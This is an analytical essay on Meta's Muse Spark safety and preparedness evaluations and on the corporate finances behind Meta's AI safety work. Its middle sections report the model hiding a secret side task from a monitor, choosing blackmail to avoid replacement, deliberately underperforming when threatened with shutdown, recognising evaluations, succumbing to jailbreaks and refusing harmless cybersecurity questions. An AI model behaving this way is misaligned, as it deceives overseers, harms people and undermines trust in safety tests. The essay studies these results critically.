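Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rated the model without safeguards "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. Meta had not shown that the model could help build a weapon, but it couldn't rule this out, which is the right basis for a high rating when the danger is this serious.

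On a test of practical questions about laboratory work with viruses, Muse Spark scored 49.7% and Llama 4 Maverick 26.1%, according to a chart in Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026). Other tests covered the hardest steps in acquiring, making and using a weapon. Muse Spark scored 66.7% on the chemical tasks, 50% on the biological ones and 92% on carrying out an attack. An open model that Meta did not name scored 53.3%, 56.3% and 92% on the same tasks. These scores suggest that much of the danger already existed outside Meta, in a model whose safeguards users could remove.

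Meta's safeguards refuse dangerous requests, detect people who keep making them and look for suspicious patterns over time. On BioTIER, a set of requests that could help someone develop a biological weapon, the Meta AI assistant refused 98% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4% and GPT-5.4 refused 75.4%. The comparison favors Meta because it tested its own finished product but tested its rivals' models through developer services, which don't include any extra protections in the rivals' apps. Still, 98% is well above the 80% that Meta gives as an example of a passing score.

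To pass, a model needs to resist only 40% of requests disguised to get past the safeguards. Meta calls these figures illustrative and says it may raise them for more dangerous models. Muse Spark's general resistance to such tricks was mediocre. When another AI spent several turns trying to make it break Meta's content rules, the attacks succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% against GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Opus. The attacks covered many kinds of forbidden content, so these rates don't show how often someone could have obtained help with a weapon.

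The safeguards also made the assistant more likely to refuse harmless questions. On cybersecurity, the model alone refused 11% of them, while the assistant's faster mode refused 30.3%.

### Hacking, and what the pass mark means

Meta rated Muse Spark's cybersecurity risk as moderate or lower. The first test in Meta's framework is a set of fairly simple hacking puzzles, and a model that solves fewer than 75% in every category gets that rating. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the puzzles in Cybench, a well-known set.

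These two percentages are not comparable, though. The 65.4% counts single attempts, while the framework gives the model ten tries at each puzzle and counts one success as enough. If a model has a 13% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is:

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

So a model can fail most of the time and still reach the 75% mark. CyScenarioBench supports Meta's rating better, since Muse Spark completed none of ten simulated attack scenarios.

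### Could it escape human control?

Meta assessed whether Muse Spark had abilities that would make it hard to control, and then whether it tended to use them.

One concern was that the model might speed up AI research so much that safety testers couldn't keep up. On a set of machine-learning competitions, it won a medal 15.8% of the time, far below the 60% that Meta would find worrying. It had 24 hours for each task but stopped after about four on average.

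Another test, SHADE-Arena, gave Muse Spark an ordinary task and a secret one, and told it that another AI was watching. An invented example would be updating a spreadsheet while secretly copying a password. Muse Spark completed both tasks 36.2% of the time, including runs in which the monitor caught it, but only 8.8% of the time without getting caught. It often did the secret task and then abandoned the ordinary one, which is likely to attract attention.

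In a test called Agentic Misalignment, Muse Spark did something harmful in 47.7% of 234 scenarios, while GPT-5.4 and Opus never did. The model being tested manages a company's email and learns, for example, that the company plans to replace it. It can prevent this only by doing harm, such as blackmailing someone.

The framework gives 50% as an example of the highest score Meta would accept on this test from a model with stronger abilities. Muse Spark scored just under that, with a margin of error extending to 52.5%. Meta published the limit on the day it released the model, so it probably already knew the score. There is no evidence that Meta chose the limit to fit the score, but a limit that allows harm in half the scenarios is hard to defend when two competitors scored zero. Meta said the risk did not yet apply because Muse Spark was a chat assistant, not an autonomous agent.

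### Deliberately failing a test

All these results depend on the model doing its best. A model that hid its abilities, a behavior researchers call sandbagging, could look safer than it was.

Meta first told Muse Spark to do badly on chemistry and biology questions but normally on general knowledge. Its scores fell by about 32 percentage points on the dangerous subjects and by less than half a point on general knowledge, so it could clearly sandbag. When Meta also asked it to keep the plan out of its written reasoning, a second AI that read the reasoning still caught more than 90% of the successful attempts, with false alarms below 5%.

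Meta then applied pressure instead of giving instructions. In the strongest version, it told the model that earlier versions had been shut down for showing too much expertise and that this one would be too if it did the same. Average scores on the dangerous subjects fell by 3.6 points, and the model's reasoning showed signs of holding back in 15.2% of cases. The decline was statistically significant on two of six question sets.

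Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, found a larger effect. When Apollo explicitly told Muse Spark how its score would affect its release, but gave it no goal to pursue, the model underperformed 32% of the time.

In its post of 8 April, Meta wrote that its evaluations "confirm" that the model lacks the autonomous ability to pose these risks. Meta was more cautious in the full report, where it described "emerging evidence" of sandbagging. It also acknowledged that a sufficiently clever model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, a possibility that tests of behaviour alone cannot rule out.

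### Apollo's finding and Meta's follow-up

Apollo also found that Muse Spark recognised alignment tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. The model called the scenarios "alignment tests", named organisations such as Apollo, and reasoned that it should behave well because this was a safety evaluation. Testers call this evaluation awareness, and it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because the model may behave differently when it doesn't recognise a test.

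Apollo's results could not show whether the awareness changed what the model did, so Meta looked into this itself. It used an AI classifier to find answers in which Muse Spark's reasoning voiced suspicion that it was in an alignment test, and compared them with the other answers from the same test. On average, 10.9% of answers contained some suspicion. The figure was 17.6% for public tests, which the model may have read about in training, and 1% for Meta's private ones. (The summary at the front of the report gives 19.8% and 2%.)

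Meta's headline result was that awareness had a statistically significant effect in 3 of 20 evaluations. That makes the problem sound rarer than it was, because the 20 include evaluations in which the model showed no awareness, so there was nothing to compare. Meta made the comparison in only ten, and some of those had almost no suspicious answers. The sycophancy test, for example, had three out of 1,319.

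These are the tests with at least 100 suspicious answers:

| What the test measures | Suspicious answers | Rate when suspicious | Rate otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining questions it can't answer | 100 of 1,178 | 82% | 57% |
| Making up details of a missing image | 208 of 2,978 | 14% | 32% |
| Following the right instruction when instructions conflict | 621 of 9,131 | 87% | 82% |
| Deceiving someone | 321 of 898 | 1% | 2% |
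| Deceiving someone in a longer conversation | 212 of 595 | 2% | 2% |

Only the first three differences are significant, so the effect appeared in three of the five tests that had a good chance of detecting it. In all three, the model behaved better when it suspected it was being tested. Neither deception test could have shown much improvement, because the model hardly ever deceived anyone in them.

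Even so, the effect on the overall scores was small. In the first test, the model scored about 25 points higher on the 8.5% of answers where it mentioned suspecting a test, which raises the total by about two points (0.085 × 25 ≈ 2.1). The true effect could be smaller, because the questions that look most like tests may also be the easiest to get right. It could also be larger, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

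### Was Meta right to release it?

Meta's main defence was that Muse Spark showed almost no awareness of being tested in the evaluations that decided the launch. The rate never rose above 2.1% on the chemical and biological questions, and the classifier found no cases in the refusal tests. Muse Spark's scores on dangerous subjects also matched what Meta expected from a model of its general ability, which makes large-scale sandbagging less likely.

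This argument is fairly convincing for weapons. Meta had already rated the model high risk, so sandbagging would have changed little. The release depended on whether the assistant refused dangerous requests, and there was no sign that it did so because it was being watched.

For loss of control, Meta relied much more on how limited the product was. Muse Spark ran mostly inside Meta's own apps, as an assistant that answered questions. In that setting, a tendency to blackmail people to avoid replacement is more a research problem than an immediate danger. The alignment tests did not prove that the model was well behaved, but Meta did not need that proof to release a chat assistant of this ability. It would need much better evidence before letting developers build agents with a Muse model, a step it took three months later.

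### Muse Spark 1.1 and the models after it

Meta first released a version called Contemplating, in which several copies of the model work on a problem together. In June, Meta gave it the same risk ratings as the original Muse Spark but ran fewer tests, on the grounds that it worked only in a chat window without tools. Contemplating was somewhat less honest under pressure, scoring 82.5% on a test where Muse Spark had scored 89.1%.

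Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, and outside developers could connect it to their own tools. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) again rated the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. This time Meta also couldn't rule out a high risk in cybersecurity. It concluded that its safeguards reduced both risks to moderate or lower.

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
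|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles solved on a single attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Successful attempts to make it break content rules | 25.2% | 0.5% |
| Successful attempts to hijack it with hidden instructions | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| Harmful actions in Agentic Misalignment | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| Score on a test of awareness of its own situation | 29.3% | 55.1% |

The figures for the older model are the ones Meta gave in July. Its April figure for breaking content rules was 44.6%, so the test or the scoring must have changed in between.

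Most of this is real progress on weaknesses Meta had admitted in April. Gray Swan, an outside security company, also found the new model far harder to hijack. The fall in harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment, from 47.7% to 1.1%, is the most impressive change and the hardest to interpret. The test is public, the first Muse Spark was good at spotting public tests, and version 1.1 was better at working out its own situation. Meta may have fixed the behaviour, or the model may have learned to recognise the scenario. Testing it on new, unpublished scenarios would help to settle this.

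Meta has kept publishing safety material as its models have taken on more work. In September 2026, Sheasha (2026) described the design of the company's new agent in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, hoping to give users a sense of "how — and how much" they could trust it. In October, Meta released a separate evaluation report with Muse Wonder and said the model checks with the user before taking important actions.

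Muse Spark Open, the downloadable copy of version 1.2 that Meta released that month, was a harder case for the framework. Filters on Meta's servers don't protect a model that runs on someone else's computer, and users can retrain a model to stop refusing, as researchers did with Llama 2 for less than $200. The April tests left out this kind of retraining because users had no access to the weights, and the July tests concentrated on the developer service. Before an open release, the framework requires Meta itself to train the model on dangerous subjects to see how dangerous it could become. To follow its own rules, Meta needed evidence that the risk stayed moderate even after someone had removed the safeguards, which high refusal rates can't provide.

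Small models can raise the same problem. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents Muse Ember as a cheap model for agents' routine work. Under the framework, it still counts as a frontier model if it is likely to match the first Muse Spark's dangerous knowledge of biology.

### Grades from outside

Apollo and Gray Swan tested the models with Meta's cooperation, and their results appear here as Meta reported them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, judges the company more independently. Its AI Safety Index gave Meta an F in December 2024 and a D in both July and December 2025. The highest grade in December 2025 was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

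For the index, a panel of outside experts grades each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for controlling far more capable AI, governance, and information sharing. The overall grade is the average. The experts work largely from what companies disclose, so a company can improve its grade by publishing more, even if its models are no safer. Meta's D also predates the second framework and every Muse report, so it reflects the company's record under Llama better than its current work.

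### What the law requires

Meta chose to publish its first framework. By the time of the second, it had less choice. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They have to:

- publish a framework for catastrophic risks, review it every year and explain any major change
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played
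- send the state summaries of the risks from using such models inside the company
- report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days
- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

Much of what Meta added in April 2026 matches this list, including model reports, internal-use reports, incident procedures and whistleblower protection. The law also counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, which may help explain why Meta added loss of control to its framework. Meta hasn't disclosed how much computing power it used to train Muse Spark, so it is unclear whether the law covered that model. If it did, Meta had to publish a report by the day of release. The full report is dated 20 days later, although Meta's posts on 8 April may have contained enough to comply.

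SB 53 also penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, by up to $1 million per violation, an amount Meta earns in less than three minutes. But the rule still gives companies a reason to avoid firm promises, because "Deploy with mitigations" is easier to comply with than "Do not release".

The EU's AI Act requires companies to test their most capable general-purpose models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. They mostly involve giving information to regulators, not the public. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

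Neither law required Meta to publish the 47.7% figure, its rivals' better scores or the details of its sandbagging tests. California's law requires a summary and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, so Meta could have described Apollo's involvement in far less detail. Meta published most of this unflattering evidence voluntarily, and it could publish less next time without breaking either law.

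## Does advertising funding explain what happened?

Meta broke up RAI in a year when its operating profit rose 62%, and published its most detailed safety tests in a year when data centres were using up most of its cash. Its support for safety work has therefore not simply risen and fallen with its finances. Advertising's share of Meta's revenue hardly changed, from 98.5% in 2018 to 97.6% in 2025, so it can't by itself explain why Meta started a team in one year and closed it in another. Reliance on advertising could still have affected which kinds of safety work Meta was likely to support.

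### The cases side by side

| Case | Stated reason | Operating profit that year | Competition in AI | Legal pressure | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018: Facebook starts SAIL and expands its work on bias | "The right thing to do" | $24.9bn, up 23% | Low | Cambridge Analytica, fear of new laws | Schroepfer, then Zuckerberg |
| 2022: Meta splits its AI division and closes Responsible Innovation | AI work often didn't reach products (for the split) | $28.9bn, down 38% | Moderate, before ChatGPT | Housing-ad lawsuit | Pesenti and Bosworth (split); unknown (closure) |
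| 2023: Meta breaks up RAI | To "better scale" for future needs | $46.8bn, up 62% | High, after ChatGPT | New rules expected | Unknown |
| 2024: Meta puts FAIR beside the GenAI group | A more coherent research roadmap | $69.4bn, up 48% | High | Low | Zuckerberg, on Bosworth's suggestion |
| 2025: Meta cuts about 600 AI jobs, some at FAIR | Faster decisions | $83.3bn, up 20% | Very high, after Llama 4 | Low | Wang announced it |
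| 2025: Meta lays off over 100 staff, mostly risk reviewers | Automation gave more reliable results | $83.3bn, up 20% | High | FTC order requiring privacy reviews | Protti announced it |
| 2026: Meta builds safety testing for Muse | To manage catastrophic risks | $76–83bn (forecast) | Very high | California and EU laws | Wang's division |

The last column is the least reliable, because the executive who signs a memo may not have made the decision.

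### The argument against advertising funding

The critics' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A company that lives on advertising gives money and status mainly to teams that increase advertising revenue.
2. Safety work earns no advertising revenue.
3. Some safety work lowers engagement, and so reduces that revenue.
4. No advertiser or investor makes safety research a condition of giving Meta money.
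5. Meta will therefore underfund safety work, or cut it when something more urgent comes along.

Hao's reporting supports the first premise, since product teams' pay depended on engagement and growth.

The second claim is true in the short run but leaves out the cost of harm. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta took a $9.89 billion charge for its settlement with the states over teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, operating profit would have been about $22.88 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), so the charge reduced it by 43%. Preventing even a small part of that harm would have saved enough to pay for a large safety team.

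But financial penalties for safety failures can come years later. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that on 21 October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica. The scandal had led Facebook to start SAIL more than eight years before the order, and Meta plans to appeal, so it may not pay for years yet. A manager who saves money on safety today could easily have left the company by the time it pays any resulting penalty.

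The third premise applies to only some safety work. Changing what the news feed promotes, or stopping chatbots from flirting with teenagers, could reduce the time people spend on Meta's apps, but checking whether a model can help someone make a virus wouldn't. If advertising affected Meta's choices, Meta would have resisted the first kind of work much more than the second, and that is roughly what happened. RAI never had a mandate to change ranking, and the GenAI group's leaders refused parental controls, but Meta published detailed tests of weapons risks. This pattern is the best evidence that advertising affected Meta's choices.

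Investors' reaction to the October results gives some support to the fourth premise. Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading, even though the company had just reported the settlement charge and the judge had issued the $25 billion order hours earlier. Investors had known about the settlement since August, and revenue was higher than analysts expected, so they were hardly rewarding Meta for harming anyone, but they were clearly more interested in growth than in the settlement or the order.

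Meta has recently gained customers who aren't advertisers. Outside developers could connect Muse Spark 1.1 to their own tools, and it was much harder to hijack than the original model. A business that lets an AI agent read its email cares about hijacking, while a shoe company advertising on Instagram has no reason to. Meta might have fixed the weakness anyway, but the timing fits the idea that safety work does better when a customer wants it.

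The advertising explanation fits FAIR worst. Most of FAIR's research did not threaten engagement, some of it improved Facebook's products, and advertising had funded it for a decade before the lab lost its independence.

### The argument that advertising profits protect research

Defenders of advertising funding can make an argument of their own:

1. Safety research and basic science can take years to produce results, and may never earn anything.
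2. A company that depends on investors' money has to keep persuading them to provide more, which makes such research hard to justify.
3. Meta's advertising business is very profitable, and Zuckerberg's votes protect him from impatient shareholders.
4. Meta can therefore keep paying for research that other companies would have to abandon.

Some historical evidence supports this. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, found that in the 1920s and 1930s, American companies close to the scientific frontier were especially likely to invest in research if they were large and had few competitors, because they could keep more of the benefits. *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America* (2025), also by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, found that the leading companies in corporate science from 1945 to 1980 tended to have more market power.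 Bell Labs, LeCun's model for FAIR, belonged to AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on American telephone service for much of the twentieth century.

FAIR's first nine years fit this pattern well. Large profits let Meta's leaders protect whatever work they want to, but that doesn't explain why they would choose safety research.

### Meta's finances, 2018 to 2026

If Meta cuts research because it can't afford it, the cuts should come in years when profits are low. If profits protect research, Meta shouldn't cut it when profits are high.

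| Year | Revenue | Operating profit | Capital spending | Reality Labs' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $55.8bn | $24.9bn | $13.9bn | Not reported |
| 2019 | $70.7bn | $24.0bn | $15.7bn | $4.5bn |
| 2020 | $86.0bn | $32.7bn | $15.7bn | $6.6bn |
| 2021 | $117.9bn | $46.8bn | $19.2bn | $10.2bn |
| 2022 | $116.6bn | $28.9bn | $32.0bn | $13.7bn |
| 2023 | $134.9bn | $46.8bn | $28.1bn | $16.1bn |
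| 2024 | $164.5bn | $69.4bn | $39.2bn | $17.7bn |
| 2025 | $201.0bn | $83.3bn | $72.2bn | $19.2bn |
| 2026 (forecast) | $255–258bn | $76–83bn | $135–145bn | $18–19bn |

The figures up to 2023 come from Meta's annual reports, and those for 2024 and 2025 from its 2025 results. The last row combines nine months of actual revenue with Meta's October forecasts, reported in 杨 (2026), *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*. The row's operating profit is forecast revenue minus forecast expenses. In July, Meta still expected to beat its 2025 profit (Meta, 2026). It then raised its expense forecast by about $10 billion, roughly the size of the settlement charge.

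A shortage of money could explain the events of 2022, when profit fell 38% and Meta closed Responsible Innovation, but it can't explain much after that. Profit had recovered to its 2021 level by the year Meta broke up RAI, and it reached new records in 2024 and 2025, when FAIR lost its independence and then some of its staff. Those years are equally a problem for defenders of advertising funding, because high profits should have protected both groups.

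Capital spending complicates this. It is mostly the cost of data centres and their chips, and it reduces profit only gradually, as the equipment loses value, so a company can report a healthy profit while running short of cash. Meta's capital spending was 21% of its revenue in 2023 and 36% in 2025, and is forecast to be more than half in 2026. Free cash flow, the cash left after paying for operations and equipment, fell from $52.1 billion in 2024 to $43.6 billion in 2025. Gerut reported that free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

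Meta has therefore started to need outside funding. It borrowed almost $30 billion in the last quarter of 2025, doubling its long-term debt to $58.7 billion. This weakens the defenders' third premise but apparently not their conclusion, since Meta tested its most capable models more in 2026 than ever before. Testing costs very little compared with a data centre, so even a company short of cash can afford it if its leaders want it.

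### Reality Labs

Reality Labs is the best evidence that Meta can pay for a long, unprofitable project. The division lost $88.1 billion between 2019 and 2025, and will have lost about $107 billion by the end of 2026. In 2025 it lost almost nine times its revenue of $2.2 billion.

Reality Labs' losses grew every year. In 2022, when Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team of two dozen people, Reality Labs lost $3.5 billion more than it had the year before. If each of RAI's roughly 25 remaining staff cost $500,000 a year, the whole team cost about $12.5 million a year. Reality Labs lost that much about every seven hours in 2023.

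This is strong evidence that an advertising company can wait for results. Investors disliked the spending, and Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* called it a "scarring" misallocation of capital that made them doubt Meta's AI plans as well. Zuckerberg was able to carry on anyway because he controls the votes.

Unlike safety research, though, Reality Labs might eventually make a lot of money. Meta reaches most of its users through phones running Apple's or Google's software, and it lists dependence on "mobile operating systems, networks, and standards that we do not control" as a business risk in its results. Successful smart glasses would reduce that dependence, while a fairness team offers no comparable business benefit. Meta's spending on Reality Labs therefore shows that it could afford to keep RAI, but not that its incentives were neutral.

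Gerut reported that Meta would move some investment to AI even from this favourite project, Reality Labs. The company expects the division's loss to shrink to about $15 billion in 2027, which would still be more than the division lost in 2022.

### The race after ChatGPT

Competition explains the timing of the later cases better than advertising does. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within 14 months Meta had formed the GenAI group, broken up RAI and moved FAIR. Llama 4's failure then led Meta to create MSL.

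It also explains how a company with record profits could run short of things its researchers needed. Even a rich company can't immediately buy more chips when every competitor wants them, or recover the months a team spends on an idea that doesn't work. A week after the October 2025 layoffs, Meta (2025) raised the low end of its 2025 expense forecast from $114 billion to $116 billion, which is further evidence that the layoffs were not meant to save money.

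The AI race explains the end of Responsible Innovation least well, because Meta closed that team in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT came out. The race also can't explain why RAI had so little influence over ranking in the years before the race began.

### One person's control

Zuckerberg's preferences explain some decisions that neither advertising nor competition explains. He made AI bias a priority in 2018, protected Reality Labs when investors objected, and, according to employees' messages, made the decision on parental controls for chatbots. He could have had a central safety team if he had wanted one as much as he wanted Reality Labs' headsets.

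Meta is now arranging to raise money without weakening that control. It plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to pay for investments and staff. The company warned that Zuckerberg's share of the votes could fall to about 53% or lower if he had to sell stock to pay a proposed California tax on billionaires, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Every shareholder would receive one new share for each share they already owned, so Zuckerberg could sell his new shares to pay the tax and keep his votes. Investors who bought the new shares would share in Meta's profits but have no vote on how it runs its research.

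The weakness of this explanation is that it fits almost anything. Zuckerberg could have reversed every decision in the table, so one can always say that he wanted whatever happened. The explanation is useful only with evidence of what he wanted, which exists for the chatbots but not for RAI's breakup. It fits the June 2022 split of the AI division worst, because Pesenti and Bosworth appear to have designed the split and there is no sign that Zuckerberg pushed for it.

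Zuckerberg's preferences also have causes. He may have lost interest in RAI because its work earned nothing, or because he was worried about OpenAI. In either case, saying that he decided would be true but wouldn't explain much.

### Legal duty

The law is a good explanation for where Meta kept up costly safety work. One example is the housing-ad system, which worked much better than the voluntary version for job and credit ads. Disclosure laws probably also explain some of the testing Meta published in 2026.

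Legal costs have also grown large enough to compete for executives' attention. Meta recorded $2.4 billion in legal charges in the second quarter of 2026, and the settlement brought the total for two quarters to about $12.3 billion. Susan Li told analysts in October that more trials over young users were coming.

The October 2025 layoffs in the risk organisation fit this explanation worst, because Meta cut reviewers while an FTC order still required privacy reviews. If Meta is right that software does the work better, it could cut those jobs and still carry out the reviews the law required. Compliance software is unlikely to flag a product that is a bad idea for reasons the law doesn't mention, which was part of what SAIL and Responsible Innovation were for.

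### Companies' retreat from science

Large American companies were giving up basic research long before Meta reorganised FAIR. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi matched 452,297 scientific papers to the companies whose employees wrote them. Their sample was 4,608 listed American companies that did research and development and had at least one patent between 1980 and 2006. Among the companies that published any papers, the average number per year fell by about 60%, while the average number of patents roughly doubled.

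Some of this happened because newer companies never published much. To remove that effect, the researchers compared each company with its own past. Companies already publishing in the early 1980s cut their output by about 25% a decade, from roughly 19 papers a year to 14. Most of the decline was in the most influential journals, where the number of papers fell by about a third. The number in the least influential journals hardly changed. IBM published 1,212 papers in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

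There are at least three possible reasons. Research might have become less valuable to the companies, it might have become more expensive, or they might have kept doing it in secret. Arora and colleagues had a clever way of separating the first two:

- If new research has become more expensive, a company that already has a lot of scientific knowledge should be worth more, because that knowledge would be costly to replace.
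- If research has become less valuable to companies, their existing knowledge should be worth less too.

The researchers looked at stock market values and at the prices companies paid to take over others. By both measures, the value of scientific knowledge fell over time but the value of patents did not, which suggests that research became less valuable to its owners. Science was still useful, since new inventions drew on it as much as before. But companies probably no longer had to do the science themselves, because they could buy ideas from universities and start-ups. The researchers suggested this explanation, along with pressure for short-term profits, but tested neither.

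Meta's recent behaviour looks similar. It bought almost half of Scale AI, recruited researchers trained by other companies, and may yet use ideas from LeCun's start-up. But buying ideas has limits. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* that universities and small companies can't fully replace corporate labs, which brought many disciplines together on a large scale. Their argument counts against Meijer's suggestion that companies should leave fundamental research to universities.

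#### When competitors use the research

A later study, *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020), is more directly relevant to FAIR's openness. It covers about 800,000 papers and 3,807 American manufacturing companies from 1980 to 2015. The researchers counted separately how often a company's own patents and its rivals' patents cited its papers. They gave more weight to a citation from another company if the two earned their money in the same markets.

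Companies published more when their own inventions used their science, and less when rivals' inventions did. By the study's estimate, it took about two citations from a company's own patents to offset three from rivals'. The balance has moved against publishing. The two kinds of citation were equally common in 1990, but rivals' were twice as common by 2015, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). The researchers did not claim to have proved causation, and a company that releases software is quite different from a manufacturer that patents machines.

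Even so, the idea explains FAIR's history rather well. When Facebook gave away PyTorch, most of the software's users were not competing with Facebook for advertisers, though Google was. Once Meta's success depended on having a better model than OpenAI and Google, the same openness helped its direct competitors, and by autumn 2025 FAIR's papers had to pass an extra review. On this account, advertising was good for open research as long as AI was not itself the product, a point that critics of advertising funding tend to miss.

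The breakup of RAI fits this explanation worst. If Meta had been cutting only the research that helped its rivals, it would have kept RAI, which did applied work on Meta's own systems. A competitor would have gained little from knowing how Fairness Flow rated Instagram's models.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind also gets most of its money from advertising, through its parent company, Alphabet. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had dismantled the team behind AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning system for predicting protein shapes. This was part of a "strategy shift", according to the headline as reproduced by Roughly Daily. AlphaFold's team had published its work, so this resembles what happened to FAIR. But Alphabet's two founders also hold most of its votes, so the similarity could come from advertising, founder control or the race both companies were in.

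OpenAI relied on investors and on selling access to its models when it created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. As Meta had with RAI, OpenAI said it would spread the work across other teams. A company can therefore dissolve a central safety team without relying on advertising, although one case can't show whether advertising makes this more likely.

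### Why a handful of companies can't settle the question

Suppose only four things matter: whether a company depends on advertising revenue, whether one or two people control it, whether it faces heavy legal pressure, and whether it is behind in the AI race. If each is yes or no, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations but only about five leading American companies to compare, so most combinations have no example. To measure the effect of advertising, one would want to compare Meta with an otherwise identical company that sold software instead, and there isn't one.

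Microsoft comes closest to a useful contrast, because it doesn't depend on advertising and no founder controls it. It also closed an ethics team in 2023 but, unlike Meta, kept other central groups. Its business customers, its shareholders or simply different managers might explain that difference.

The companies' published research has moved in the same direction. The Social Science Research Council's *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, comparing Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Meta's move from studying bias in its products to testing its most capable models was therefore part of a wider trend that included companies with no advertising business. However, papers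 are a poor measure of safety work, because a company can do a great deal of it without publishing.

A change in how one company is funded would be better evidence, because its leaders and history would stay the same. Meta has started charging developers for its models, but advertising still brought in 97.6% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the same share as in 2025.
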